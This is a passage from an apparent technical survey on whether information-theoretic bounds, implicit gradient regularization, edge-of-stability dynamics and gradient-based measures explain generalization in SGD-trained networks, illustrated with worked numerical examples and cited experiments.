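Neu and colleagues concede that their bounds favor large batches, and this also shows in their rates for smooth losses. Batches of about √n examples improve the order of the bound from n^(−1/3) to 1/√n, and larger batches bring no further improvement.

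The effect is strong in Wang and Mao's 2022 bound, which is proportional to the cube root of η²T · ΣVₜ · tr H, where T is the number of steps. For a fixed number of passes, halving the batch size doubles T. It also doubles the dispersion Vₜ at each step if gradient noise makes up most of that dispersion. If the Hessian trace, tr H, stays the same, the product then grows eightfold and the bound doubles. The trace would have to fall to an eighth of its value to keep the bound unchanged. If the learning rate is halved along with the batch size, the bound still rises by about 26% for the same trace.

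In *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that as they reduced the batch size for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the measured generalization gap fell but Wang and Mao's bound rose. The bound's flatness term followed the gap to some extent, while its trajectory term moved the other way. They suggest that gradient variance reflects flatness only under extra conditions, such as a loss near zero.

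### Barely training makes the bound small

An untrained model has no generalization gap on average, and its trajectory term is zero. Neu and colleagues note that their rates improve with fewer steps and smaller learning rates, but both changes can hurt the fit to the training data. Even their 1/√n rate for large batches assumes that the learning rates sum to a constant that doesn't depend on the amount of data.

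In the million-parameter example, reducing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 would lower the bound from 2.6 to 0.12 if the dispersion and Hessian trace stayed the same. But the learning rates would then sum to 10 instead of 1,000, and the model might learn very little.

A useful guarantee must therefore also cover the optimization error, which is how far the final training loss lies above its minimum. On average,

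population loss − lowest possible population loss ≤ generalization gap + optimization error.

This holds because the minimum of the training loss is, on average, no higher than the lowest population loss. An algorithm that ignores its data makes the first term on the right zero but usually leaves the second large.

### Convex problems on which information bounds fail

Information bounds can fail on convex problems even when training succeeds. The main results concern losses whose gradient norm never exceeds a constant L, with parameters confined to a ball of fixed radius. For these problems, stability arguments bound the generalization gap of full-batch gradient descent at order 1/√n with suitable settings, where n is the number of training examples, regardless of the number of parameters. Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization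 Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, constructed a problem of this kind on which mutual-information bounds do not shrink as n grows.

Each example z in their construction is a list of d fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1. The loss is

ℓ(w, z) = Σ zⱼwⱼ² + κ Σ zⱼwⱼ + max(0, largest wⱼ),

where κ is a tiny positive constant and the sums run over the d coordinates. Training starts at w = 0. For n = 20, their formulas give 800 steps, a learning rate of 0.005 and about 629 million parameters.

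A coordinate is 0 in all 20 training examples with probability 2⁻²⁰, so this happens in about 600 coordinates. In these coordinates, the first two terms of the training loss vanish, and the last term moves the parameters one at a time from 0 to −0.005. All the other parameters stay extremely close to 0, so the trained parameters show which coordinates are 0 in every training example.

This list identifies the training examples, because a new example has only a 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ chance of having zeros in all 600 places. The list contains about 8,900 nats of information. For a ball of radius 1, Haghifam and colleagues bound the generalization gap by L√(2I/n), where I is the mutual information between the parameters and the training set. With L = 4, the bound is about 119, while the actual gap is about 0.0075, half the squared length of the parameter vector.

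Adding noise does not solve the problem. Noise with a total length of 0.1 raises the population loss by about 0.005, which is already comparable to the gap. That noise is spread over 629 million coordinates, so its standard deviation in each is only 0.000004, and the shifts of 0.005 remain easy to detect.

Haghifam and colleagues prove that the bound stays above a positive constant as n grows, even if someone who knows the data distribution chooses the noise level. PAC-Bayesian bounds and several bounds based on individual examples fail on the same construction. Peng and colleagues include the dispersion bounds among those that fail.

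The proof counts the noise's effects on the training and population losses separately. If these effects could cancel, unlimited noise would erase all the information and the remaining terms would equal the generalization gap, making the bound true but uninformative.

*Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2023) extends the problem from gradient descent to every accurate algorithm. The loss is ‖w − z‖², where each coordinate of z is 1/√d or −1/√d, chosen by a biased coin flip. The best w is the mean of z. An algorithm that estimates this mean well for every set of biases must depend on the training data in many coordinates, and each of these coordinates contains a little information about the examples. For some set of biases, the total information is at least of order d/(ε⁵n⁶), up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the permitted error. The generalization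 gap, however, does not grow with d, and is at most 2/n if the algorithm returns the training average.

How badly the bound fails on this example depends on R. With 1,000 examples and a million fair-coin coordinates, the training average contains about 4.2 million nats of information. The loss lies between 0 and 4, so R can be 2. The Xu–Raginsky bound is then about 183, while the gap is 0.002. But for any fixed w in the unit ball, the loss varies only through a sum of independent coordinates, so R can be as small as 2/√d, or 0.002. The bound then falls to about 0.18 and no longer grows with the number of parameters. Livni's result about the information still holds, but this example makes the bound useless only when R is taken from the range of the loss.

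Conditional mutual information is a later measure that cannot be infinite. Its definition starts with n random pairs of examples, and a coin flip for each pair decides which of its two examples is used for training. The measure is how much information the trained parameters give about the n coin flips to someone who knows all the pairs, so it is at most n bits.

Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that this limit is not enough. They constructed a convex problem on which every algorithm that comes within ε of the lowest population loss reveals at least order 1/ε² bits about its training data for some data distribution. About 1/ε² examples are enough to learn the problem, and at that sample size the bound is a constant, although the true error is only ε. If the loss curves upward by a fixed amount in every direction,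 the number of bits and the number of examples are both of order 1/ε, so the bound is again a constant. In these problems, an observer can identify a constant fraction of the training examples from the trained model.

These worst cases use specially built distributions and very many parameters, so they do not prove that the bounds are loose for an ordinary image classifier. Haghifam and colleagues point out that bounds based on conditional mutual information can reach the best possible rates in binary classification.

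One reply is to measure the information in a simpler model. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) does this by projecting the trained parameters onto a few random directions and rounding the result. It then adds the difference between the original and simplified models' generalization gaps to the bound. The resulting bound is of order 1/√n on the problems of Livni and of Attias and colleagues. An accurate model can therefore contain a lot of information about its training set while a compressed version with nearly the same generalization gap contains little.

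### A path that knows the whole training run

Peng and colleagues also replace the trained model with a nearby one. In the proof, they shift every SGD update by an amount that may depend on the training data, all batches and gradients, and even the final parameters. They call the result an omniscient trajectory, and they add Gaussian noise of a fixed size to keep the information finite. Unlike this shift, the noise in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* may depend only on the past.

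Let D be the total change in the parameters during training, G the sum of the shifts, and s² the total noise variance in each coordinate. If the shifts are spread over the steps in the best way, the bound becomes

gap ≤ (R/s)√(E‖D − E[D] + G‖²/n) + penalty + flatness term.

The penalty is the average increase in training loss from the shift G minus the increase in population loss. The number of steps no longer appears explicitly, because the first term depends on how much D differs between runs, not on the path's length.

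Moving the parameters in a flat direction hardly changes the loss, so G can cancel most of the deviation there with little penalty. In sharp directions, the same shift may incur a large penalty. The bound is therefore smaller when the final parameters vary between runs mainly in flat directions.

Peng and colleagues trained six ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 at each setting and report that their bound was only a few percent above the true generalization gap. The bound followed the gap as they changed the batch size and learning rate. It also reflected the improvement from stronger weight decay, which some earlier bounds did not. The trajectory term still moved the wrong way when the learning rate changed, but this had little effect because almost all of the bound came from the penalty.

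The formula for G suggests a less impressive reason for the close fit. λ sets how much weight G gives to reducing the first term relative to keeping the penalty small. As λ grows, G approaches −(D − E[D]), which moves every run to its starting point plus the average change E[D]. These parameters do not depend on the run's own training set, so their expected gap is zero. The first term therefore vanishes and the penalty equals the original model's entire gap, which reduces the bound to the trivial statement that the gap is no larger than itself.

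In their main comparison across batch sizes and learning rates, Peng and colleagues used λ = 10⁹, which is practically this limit. The bound's small difference from the true gap therefore mostly reflects how well they approximated the penalty. They estimated the penalty from gradients and curvature on held-out data, and they name the bound's reliance on population gradients as its major limitation.

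For convex problems, they do escape the impossibility results. For each training example zᵢ, replace the trained parameters W with their average W̄ᵢ over all possible values of zᵢ, keeping the other examples fixed. Since W̄ᵢ does not depend on zᵢ, its expected loss is the same on zᵢ as on a new example. Returning to W changes each of these two losses by at most L‖W − W̄ᵢ‖, so

gap ≤ (2L/n) Σ E‖W − W̄ᵢ‖.

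For full-batch gradient descent, this is at most 8L²η√T + 8L²ηT/n. With Haghifam and colleagues' settings, T = 2n² and η = 1/(n√(5n)), both terms are of order 1/√n. But the information term is now zero, so only a stability bound remains. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that most of the information-theoretic part disappears here and in their experiments. Their extension to other accurate algorithms is preliminary and requires the optimization error to vanish.

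### What a loose bound can show

Any bound below the largest possible loss is a guarantee, even if it is several times the true gap. Haghifam and colleagues cite such guarantees for deep networks trained with SGLD. The dispersion bounds for plain SGD are harder to use as guarantees because they contain population gradients or depend on assumptions about the population loss. Someone with enough held-out data to estimate those quantities can measure the gap directly.

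Even a loose bound gives sufficient conditions for a small generalization gap. If gradients vary little between examples throughout training and the final loss is flat enough, the model must generalize. A model can also generalize when the bound is large, as gradient descent does on Haghifam and colleagues' problem.

A bound also does not prove that reducing one of its terms will narrow the generalization gap. Wang and Mao's bound followed the gap across levels of label noise, but changing the labels does not isolate the effect of gradient variance, a limitation shared by Zhou and colleagues' experiments. When the batch size changes, the trajectory term and the gap can move in opposite directions. Even if a gradient-norm penalty or clipping rule lowers the bound, its effect on new data must still be tested directly.

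## Does SGD reduce gradient norm and noise by itself?

Neu and colleagues left open why SGD would follow a path with little gradient variance. One possible reason is that ordinary training already contains a weak penalty on gradients. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η closely follows the smooth path of steepest descent on a modified loss,

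L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²,

where L is the training loss. Smith and colleagues derived a similar result for mini-batches, in which the extra term also contains the gradient noise.

### The penalty in a finite step

Gradient flow moves the parameters continuously with velocity −∇L. The gradient changes along the way, so after a time η the flow has moved them from w to about

w − η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L,

where H is the Hessian. A gradient descent step uses the gradient at the starting point throughout and ends at w − η∇L. The two end points differ by −(η²/2)H∇L. To make a flow end where the step does, we must add −(η/2)H∇L to its velocity. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so this extra velocity equals −(η/4)∇‖∇L‖², which is steepest descent on the penalty. The error left after one step is of order η³ instead of η². Numerical analysts call this method backward error analysis.

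For the loss ½hw² with ηh = 0.1, a gradient descent step multiplies w by 0.9. Over the same time, gradient flow multiplies w by 0.9048 on the original loss and by 0.9003 on the modified loss.

The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it does not move the minimum in this example. Barrett and Dherin prove that the modified loss keeps every local minimum of the original and has the same global minima. The penalty therefore does not help training escape from a poor minimum and can only change which minimum it reaches.

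The model from the first section, with loss ½(pq − 1)², shows how. Gradient flow keeps p² − q² constant, while each gradient descent step multiplies it by 1 − η²(pq − 1)². Starting from p = 3 and q = 1, gradient flow reaches a solution with a Hessian trace of 8.25, while gradient descent reaches a trace of 7.94 at η = 0.1 and 6.35 at η = 0.2. Barrett and Dherin found the same pattern in their experiments on this model. But these solutions all compute the same function, so the flatter ones generalize no better.

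Barrett and Dherin also trained five-layer networks on MNIST with learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. At the point of highest test accuracy, networks trained with larger learning rates had smaller gradients, higher accuracy and more resistance to random changes in their parameters. Wider networks also had smaller gradients, but this measure divides the squared norm by the number of parameters, which itself lowers the value for wider networks. The penalty in the modified loss is the same with or without this division.

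*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the strength of the penalty from how far training steps depart from gradient flow. The paper reports that this method recovers the predicted regularization, and that gradients were smaller and test accuracy was higher when regularization was stronger.

### How shuffled batches add a noise penalty

Suppose SGD shuffles the training set and divides it into m = n/b batches, which it uses once each. Let ĝₖ and Hₖ be the gradient and Hessian of batch k at the start of the pass. Every step slightly changes the gradients of the batches that follow. To second order, the pass ends at

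w − mηḡ + η² Σ Hⱼĝₖ,

where the sum runs over all pairs in which batch k comes before batch j. Each order of the batches is as likely as its reverse, so on average the sum is half of the total over all pairs of different batches:

½(m²Hḡ − Σ Hₖĝₖ).

Gradient flow on the full training loss produces the term ½m²Hḡ in the same time. The other term is missing from the flow. It arises because no batch follows itself within a pass, and it equals −¼∇Σ‖ĝₖ‖². Dividing by the elapsed time mη gives the modified loss

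L + (η/4) · average of ‖ĝₖ‖².

By the identity for the squared norm, averaging over all ways to form the batches gives

L + (η/4)‖ḡ‖² + (η/4) · (n − b)/(b(n − 1)) · tr Σ.

A larger learning rate strengthens both penalties, while a smaller batch strengthens only the noise penalty, which is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size (η/b). When noise makes up most of the mini-batch gradient, changing the learning rate and batch size by the same factor therefore leaves the total penalty about the same.

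Unlike the full-batch penalty, the noise penalty can move a minimum. Take one parameter and two training examples, with losses (3/2)(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)². Their gradients are 3(w − 1) and w + 1. The average gradient is 2w − 1, so the training loss is lowest at w = 0.5. The variance of the gradients is (w − 2)², so penalizing it pulls w toward 2. With batches of one, the modified loss is lowest at 0.533 for η = 0.1 and at 0.56 for η = 0.2. Under the exact SGD updates, the average of w at the end of each pass settles at 2/(4 − 3η), which is 0.541 for η = 0.1 and 0.588 for η = 0.2. With both examples in the batch, it settles at 0.5.

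The noise penalty depends on shuffling. If SGD instead draws every batch independently, the sum over pairs averages ½m(m − 1)Hḡ, so only the full-batch penalty remains. In the example, the average of w then settles at exactly 0.5.

The derivation also requires the learning rate times the number of batches per pass to be small, which Smith and colleagues call "an extreme approximation". With 500 copies of each example, batches of one and a learning rate of 0.1, the modified loss still predicts a shift of about 0.033 from the minimum, but the actual shift is about 0.0004. A pass now takes 1,000 steps, and the effect of each step fades long before the pass ends, so shuffled batches act almost like independent ones. In their main experiments on CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images, batches of 32 and a learning rate of 1/64, the learning rate times the number of batches per pass is about 24.

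Their result applies to SGD with a constant learning rate and no momentum, and it describes the average over batch orders rather than any single run. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) avoids the restriction to short passes by analyzing each step separately. It treats a step as descent on that batch's loss plus η/4 times the squared norm of that loss's gradient, so the modified loss changes from batch to batch. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) applies backward error analysis to Adam and RMSProp.

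### Large steps and the edge of stability

If ηh = 2.5 in the quadratic example, each step multiplies w by −1.5 and training diverges, whereas the modified loss predicts a factor of about 0.004. In general, gradient descent is unstable in any direction whose curvature exceeds 2/η. An ordinary flow along a line cannot reproduce the jumps from one side of the minimum to the other, so *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* (2023) uses a flow with complex numbers to describe the divergence.

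In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that full-batch training usually reaches this threshold. They tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which they call the sharpness. Under gradient flow, the sharpness kept rising for most of training, and in one image classifier it went from 6.3 to a peak of about 2,228. At ordinary learning rates, it rose to 2/η and stayed there or just above, while the loss decreased unevenly. When they reduced the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness started to rise again. They state that they do not claim any connection between sharpness and generalization.

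Damian and colleagues explained in 2023 why training does not diverge. Suppose the parameters oscillate with displacement x along the direction of highest curvature, where the curvature, or sharpness, is S. The third-order term in the expansion of the loss adds ½x²∇S to the gradient. This contribution has the same sign on both sides of the oscillation, so the steps gradually move the parameters toward lower sharpness. Once S falls below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks and the sharpness can rise again.

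The modified loss does not capture this mechanism. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) reports that the modified loss followed gradient descent slightly better than gradient flow did before the threshold, but failed at the edge of stability, where most of the departure from gradient flow occurs. The paper instead describes the path averaged over the oscillations. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) uses three coupled equations to follow the center of the path and the direction and size of the oscillation.

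At the edge of stability, large steps limit curvature but can increase the gradient norm. With step size η and curvature 2/η, an oscillation with mean squared displacement v adds 4v/η² to the mean squared gradient norm. For η = 0.01 and a typical displacement of 0.01, it adds 4, even if the gradient at the center of the oscillation is close to zero.

With mini-batches, the sharpness levels off below 2/η, and smaller batches keep it lower. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that another quantity settles at 2/η instead:

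batch sharpness = E[ĝᵀĤĝ] / E‖ĝ‖²,

where Ĥ is the Hessian of the batch's own loss. It measures the curvature that a step meets on the batch that produced it. They found the same level across batch sizes and learning rates, in several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on images of house numbers. Oscillation alone does not prove that training has reached this edge, since SGD with a constant learning rate also wobbles around a minimum in a flat region. To tell the two apart, they raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size during training. Noise-driven wobbling only grew larger and settled again, whereas at the edge the loss jumped. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) finds a similar regime for SGD with momentum, with limits that depend on the batch size.

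Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, calculate how far gradient noise lowers the sharpness S. Let α be the rate at which descent on the loss raises S, and β the squared length of the gradient of S, leaving out its component along the steepest direction. The rise and the opposing force from the oscillation balance when the mean of x² is 2α/β. If S = 2/η + y, a step changes x to −(1 + ηy)x minus η times the noise. The mean of x² stays constant only if

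(2α/β)(1 − (1 + ηy)²) = η²σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the mini-batch noise in the steepest direction. For small ηy this gives

S ≈ 2/η − ηβσ²/(4α).

If α and β stay the same, halving the batch size doubles σ², which doubles the distance below 2/η. Here, noise leads SGD to flatter regions even though nothing penalizes the noise itself.

### The bootstrap argument

Lan and colleagues connect the noise penalty to generalization through the bootstrap, a statistical method that resamples a data set to estimate how much a result would vary between samples. They start from the identity behind the stability bounds, which compares the loss on an example with and without that example in the training set. Let w be the parameters trained on the original set and wᵢ those trained after replacing example i with a new one. Expanding the loss to second order, they obtain

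expected gap ≈ ½ E tr(HV),

where V is the average of (wᵢ − w)(wᵢ − w)ᵀ over all replacements and H is the Hessian of the training loss. They call V the algorithmic variability.

The expansion also has a first-order term, the gradient on one training example times the change in the parameters. Lan and colleagues drop it because they assume the full-batch gradient is small at the end of training, but the gradients on individual examples can still be large when their average is small. For example, if w is the mean of 1,000 numbers with variance 1 and the loss is ½(w − z)², the expected generalization gap is 0.001. Replacing one number changes w by an average squared amount of 0.000002, so the formula gives only 0.000001, and the first-order term supplies the rest.

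A second problem remains even when every per-example gradient is zero. The gap depends on how much replacing an example changes the loss on that same example, but the formula averages the Hessian and the parameter changes separately. For example, a linear model can be trained from zero on 1,000 inputs of length 1, all at right angles to one another, with random labels of 1 or −1. It fits the training set exactly and predicts zero on any new input at right angles to these, so with half squared error the gap is 0.5. Replacing an example changes the prediction on only one of the original inputs. The formula averages this change over all 1,000 inputs and gives 0.0005. Smaller labels would shrink both numbers by the same factor.

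The link between sensitivity and the gap does not depend on this formula, because the stability identity is exact. Lan and colleagues bound the Hessian-weighted variability by a sum over training steps. At each step, one term contains the population covariance of the per-example gradients, and the other contains the squared deviation of that step's gradient from the population gradient. SGD samples its batches from the training set, so their covariance provides a bootstrap estimate of the first term. The paper proves that this estimate converges as the training set grows, but only for a fixed number of steps, and a complete pass takes more steps on a larger set.

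Since Smith and colleagues' modified loss penalizes tr Σ, Lan and colleagues conclude that SGD reduces the first part by itself. They extend this claim to batches drawn with replacement, but independent draws do not produce the noise penalty at this order. The penalty also weights all directions equally, while Lan and colleagues' bound weights each direction by its curvature.

#### Their experiments

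The earlier example of a spurious minimum comes from Lan and colleagues' toy experiment. Each of the 30 functions in the pool has a minimum at (7, 7) and a second critical point at one of eight other places. The second point is a maximum with probability 0.35 and otherwise a minimum. They built ten training losses and ran each algorithm from 100 starting points for 200 steps. In the case they show, SGD left the deeper and wider minimum at (7, 1) and settled near (7, 7).

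SGD reached an average test loss of 5.33. Full-batch descent reached at least 11.00, whether it ran without noise or with Gaussian noise that did not depend on the data. Random motion alone therefore does not explain SGD's advantage. However, all the functions share the minimum at (7, 7), so the better solution has low gradient noise by design. The learning rate also started at 0.4, so noise may have carried SGD out of the spurious minimum even where the small-step theory does not apply.

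Lan and colleagues then added two explicit penalties to SGD. The first is proportional to tr Σ, and the second to the squared distance between the current example's gradient and the full-batch gradient. They tested both on a diagonal linear network, which multiplies each input by the product of two parameters. The task had 40 training examples and 100 inputs, only five of which affected the output. Most penalized runs had a lower test loss than plain SGD. Using both penalties, with the second twice as strong as the first, lowered the best loss by 14% compared with the first penalty alone.

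This comparison does not clearly separate the two parts of the bound. At fixed parameters, both penalties have an average of tr Σ over a random choice of example. The improvement may come from penalizing the same example that SGD uses in the update, or from the choice of penalty strengths.

For a convolutional network on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, they used only the second penalty and left out the full-batch gradient, which makes it a penalty on the squared mini-batch gradient norm. Small penalties consistently lowered the test loss compared with SGD with weight decay. Larger penalties helped more at small learning rates but could raise the test loss at larger learning rates. Training took about 2.2 times as long. This test cannot show whether the benefit came from less gradient noise or from a smaller average gradient.

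### Does less noise cause the smaller gap?

The theorem about shuffled SGD shows that, for short passes and small learning rates, the average path is biased toward regions with little gradient noise. The theorem does not cover performance on new data. Takeuchi's formula implies that reducing tr Σ does little for generalization if the remaining noise lies in flat directions.

Smith and colleagues tested whether the penalty affects test accuracy by changing it without changing the learning rate. They trained a Wide-ResNet image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 passes over the data and added an explicit penalty on the squared mini-batch gradient norm. At a learning rate of 1/512, the explicit penalty raised test accuracy significantly. The best coefficient was 1/64, which was also the best learning rate without the explicit penalty. Adding the explicit penalty also made the same learning rate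 best for both training and test accuracy, whereas without it the best learning rate for test accuracy was 16 times the best one for training accuracy.

Test accuracy was similar across batch sizes when the ratio of the penalty coefficient to the batch size was constant. This suggests that the noise part of the penalty matters more than the full-batch part, which does not depend on batch size. The experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation between learning rate and accuracy, but it does not show that unpenalized SGD generalizes well for the same reason.

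Another experiment replaced each SGD update with k smaller steps on the same batch, each with learning rate η/k. To first order in η, this leaves the noise unchanged but makes the implicit penalty k times weaker. With 400 passes through the data and the best learning rate for each k, test accuracy fell from 93.5% for ordinary SGD to 88.8% for k = 16. The size of the noise alone therefore cannot explain the benefit of ordinary SGD. The weaker implicit penalty could explain the drop in accuracy, but so could the edge of stability, because smaller steps allow sharper solutions.

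Other evidence suggests that SGD's noise is not always important. Full-batch training with an explicit gradient penalty can match SGD's performance. In deep linear networks with small initial weights, Corlouer and colleagues found that noise mainly delayed the learning of each component of the target and did not change the order in which the network learned them. Without label noise, the final distribution along the components they analyzed was the same as for gradient flow. They also cite 2024 experiments by Vyas and colleagues on single-pass training, in which switching from high to low noise led to the same solution as low noise throughout. But they cite a 2021 result by Pesme and colleagues that noise leads diagonal linear networks to solutions with fewer active inputs.

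## Do gradients measured during training predict the gap?

If gradients during training affect generalization, measuring them should help rank trained networks by their generalization gap. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test of this kind. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on two image data sets and compared about 40 measures, including the variance of per-example gradients.

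### Thousands of networks compared

For their main analysis, Jiang and colleagues trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) with three values each. They stopped training at a loss of 0.01, because otherwise a measure might only reflect how closely each network had fitted its training data. They measured the gap in accuracy instead of loss.

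They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation τ, which compares every pair of networks. τ is the share of pairs in which the network with the higher value of the measure has the larger gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller gap. A τ of 0.3 therefore means the measure ranks about 65% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

A measure can have a fairly high τ by tracking only one influential hyperparameter. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that ranked networks by depth alone, and guessed between networks of equal depth, would have a τ of 0.362. So they also computed τ within groups of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, then averaged over all the groups and over the seven hyperparameters. The depth-only measure scores just 0.11 on this average, which they call Ψ.

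The table gives the results for gradient variance. The last column shows how well the usual rule of thumb for each hyperparameter, such as "a higher learning rate narrows the gap", ranked the same networks.

| Hyperparameter varied | Variance after one epoch | Variance at the end | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.071 | 0.452 | 0.652 |
| Dropout | 0.378 | 0.119 | 0.969 |
| Learning rate | 0.376 | 0.427 | 0.733 |
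| Depth | −0.517 | 0.141 | 0.909 |
| Optimizer | 0.121 | 0.245 | −0.055 |
| Weight decay | 0.221 | 0.432 | 0.735 |
| Width | 0.037 | 0.230 | 0.171 |
| Average (Ψ) | 0.098 | 0.292 | – |
| All pairs (τ) | 0.070 | 0.311 | – |

After one epoch, or pass through the data, gradient variance predicted the gap barely better than guessing. At the end of training, it was positively correlated with the gap for every hyperparameter. Jiang and colleagues believed nobody had observed this before. But for five of the seven hyperparameters, the setting alone gave a better ranking than gradient variance. The best measure in the study, based on how far the parameters can move relative to their size before accuracy drops, had a τ of 0.484 and a Ψ of 0.516.

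The result was weaker on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. There the final variance had a τ of 0.059 and a Ψ of 0.131, and its correlation was negative when only dropout changed.

Even a consistent correlation can arise because a hyperparameter changes both the gradients and the gap. To reduce this problem, Jiang and colleagues measured how much a ranking by gradient variance reduces uncertainty about the ranking by gap when up to two hyperparameters are already known. In the least favorable case, the variance at the end of training removed about 3% of that uncertainty, compared with 0.1% for the variance after one epoch and 5% for the best measure. They call their approach only a small step toward identifying causes.

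### Averages can hide failures

An average τ of 0.3 could come from a measure that ranks 65% of pairs correctly in every comparison, or from one that ranks all pairs correctly in 65% of comparisons and none correctly in the rest. Dziugaite and co-authors examined this problem in 2020 and found that how reliable a measure appears can depend strongly on the experimental conditions.

In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) follow up both studies. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the usual test images, corrupted versions, and sequences of slightly perturbed images. The task stays the same and only the images change, which they call covariate shift. The gap is training accuracy minus accuracy on the chosen test images.

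Their benchmark groups five gradient measures together: the variance of mini-batch gradients during training, the same variance at the end, the ratio of variance to squared mean gradient, the gradient norm, and the norm of the gradient with respect to the input image. The average Ψ of this group was:

| Network | Usual test images | Corrupted | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small three-layer network | 0.006 | 0.043 | 0.121 |
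| ResNetV2-32 | 0.064 | 0.108 | 0.151 |
| Network-in-Network | −0.086 | 0.237 | 0.256 |

The group had almost no predictive value on the usual test images. This is most surprising for Network-in-Network, because Jiang and colleagues used a similar design and found a Ψ of 0.292 for final gradient variance. One possible reason is that Nakai and colleagues trained every network for 100 epochs instead of stopping at a fixed loss, so their networks fitted the training data to different degrees. Another is that the group average combines measures that may behave differently.

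The gradients correlated more strongly with the gap on altered images, particularly for Network-in-Network. The correlations generally weakened when Nakai and colleagues replaced training accuracy with accuracy on the usual test images, a comparison that isolates the drop in accuracy caused by altering the images.

They also checked individual comparisons, as Dziugaite and co-authors had done. For Network-in-Network on corrupted images, many of the measures in the benchmark did no better than chance at ranking networks that differed only in learning rate, but were more reliable when only weight decay changed.

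Nakai and colleagues used each measure to choose one network from a set, and scored the choice from 0 (the smallest gap on altered images) to 1 (the largest). The gradient measures averaged 0.221, compared with 0.394 for a random choice and 0.178 for choosing by accuracy on held-out clean images. The best published score among them, 0.135, came from the gradient with respect to the input image, which measures sensitivity to changes in the image. The theory uses gradients with respect to the parameters instead.

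### Gradient dispersion over a training run

A measure's value also depends on when it is taken. Wang and Mao recorded gradient dispersion throughout training for the same kinds of network on which they had computed their bound. They found three phases, which were clearest when some labels were random:

- At first the dispersion fell quickly and stayed low, while training and test accuracy rose together.
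- It then climbed to a peak as the two accuracies moved apart and the network memorized random labels.
- Finally it fell again to a low value, but the network continued to overfit until training accuracy peaked and test accuracy reached its lowest point.

Memorization started at the low point in dispersion before the climb, and Wang and Mao used this observation to design a clipping rule. But dispersion is low both before memorization starts and after it is complete, so a low value alone can't distinguish the two stages.

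The loss function explains why gradients become small even on memorized examples. For cross-entropy, the gradient on one example is

g = Σ (pₖ − yₖ)∇fₖ,

where the sum runs over the classes, fₖ is the network's score for class k, pₖ is the probability it assigns to that class, and yₖ is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others. Once the network gives the label a probability close to 1, every factor pₖ − yₖ is close to zero. This happens whether the label is right or wrong.

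Suppose there are ten classes and 20% of the labels are random in both the training and the test data. A random label has a one in ten chance of being correct, so no model can be expected to exceed 82% accuracy on new examples. A network that has memorized every training label has 100% training accuracy and therefore a gap of at least 18 percentage points. But its training gradients can be arbitrarily small if it assigns high enough probability to those labels.

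Measuring dispersion on training data also misses one of its two parts, the squared distance between the full-batch gradient and the population gradient. After memorization, the population gradient can be large because the network makes wrong predictions with high confidence on many new examples. Wang and Mao's estimate comes from training batches, so it can become small while the true dispersion remains high. Their bound also sums dispersion over all steps, so the earlier peak still contributes even if the final value is low.

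These findings are compatible with the positive correlation that Jiang and colleagues found at the end of training. Within a single run, the factors pₖ − yₖ shrink as the loss falls, and this can cause most of the change in the gradient norm. Jiang and colleagues compared networks at nearly the same loss, where these factors are similar, so the remaining differences in gradient variance come largely from ∇fₖ, which measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters.

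### A large Fisher trace early in training

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, found a stronger signal early in training. They measured the trace of the Fisher information F,

tr F = E‖g(x, ŷ)‖²,

where ŷ is a random label that follows the network's own predictions.

The trace is computed without the true labels, so fitting the training labels does not by itself make it vanish, though it shrinks when the network's predictions become very confident.

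Jastrzębski and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar data set with 100 classes) and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. In each run they recorded the Fisher trace when the training loss reached a fixed level, after two to seven epochs. Runs with a larger early trace had lower final test accuracy, both across learning rates and, on the two CIFAR sets, across batch sizes. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a learning rate of 0.001 caused a sharp early rise in the trace and strong overfitting, while the tuned rate of 0.0316 did not. They call this rise "catastrophic Fisher explosion" and connect it to the edge of stability, because a smaller learning rate lets training enter regions of higher curvature, and the Fisher trace is close to the Hessian trace in their networks.

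This seems to conflict with the low Ψ of 0.098 for gradient variance after one epoch. But that Ψ is an average over seven hyperparameters, and it includes a strongly negative score for depth, which Jastrzębski and colleagues held fixed in each comparison. The other six hyperparameters average 0.20, and learning rate alone scores 0.376. The two studies also measured different quantities, and only Jastrzębski and colleagues waited until all runs had reached the same training loss.

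#### Penalizing the trace

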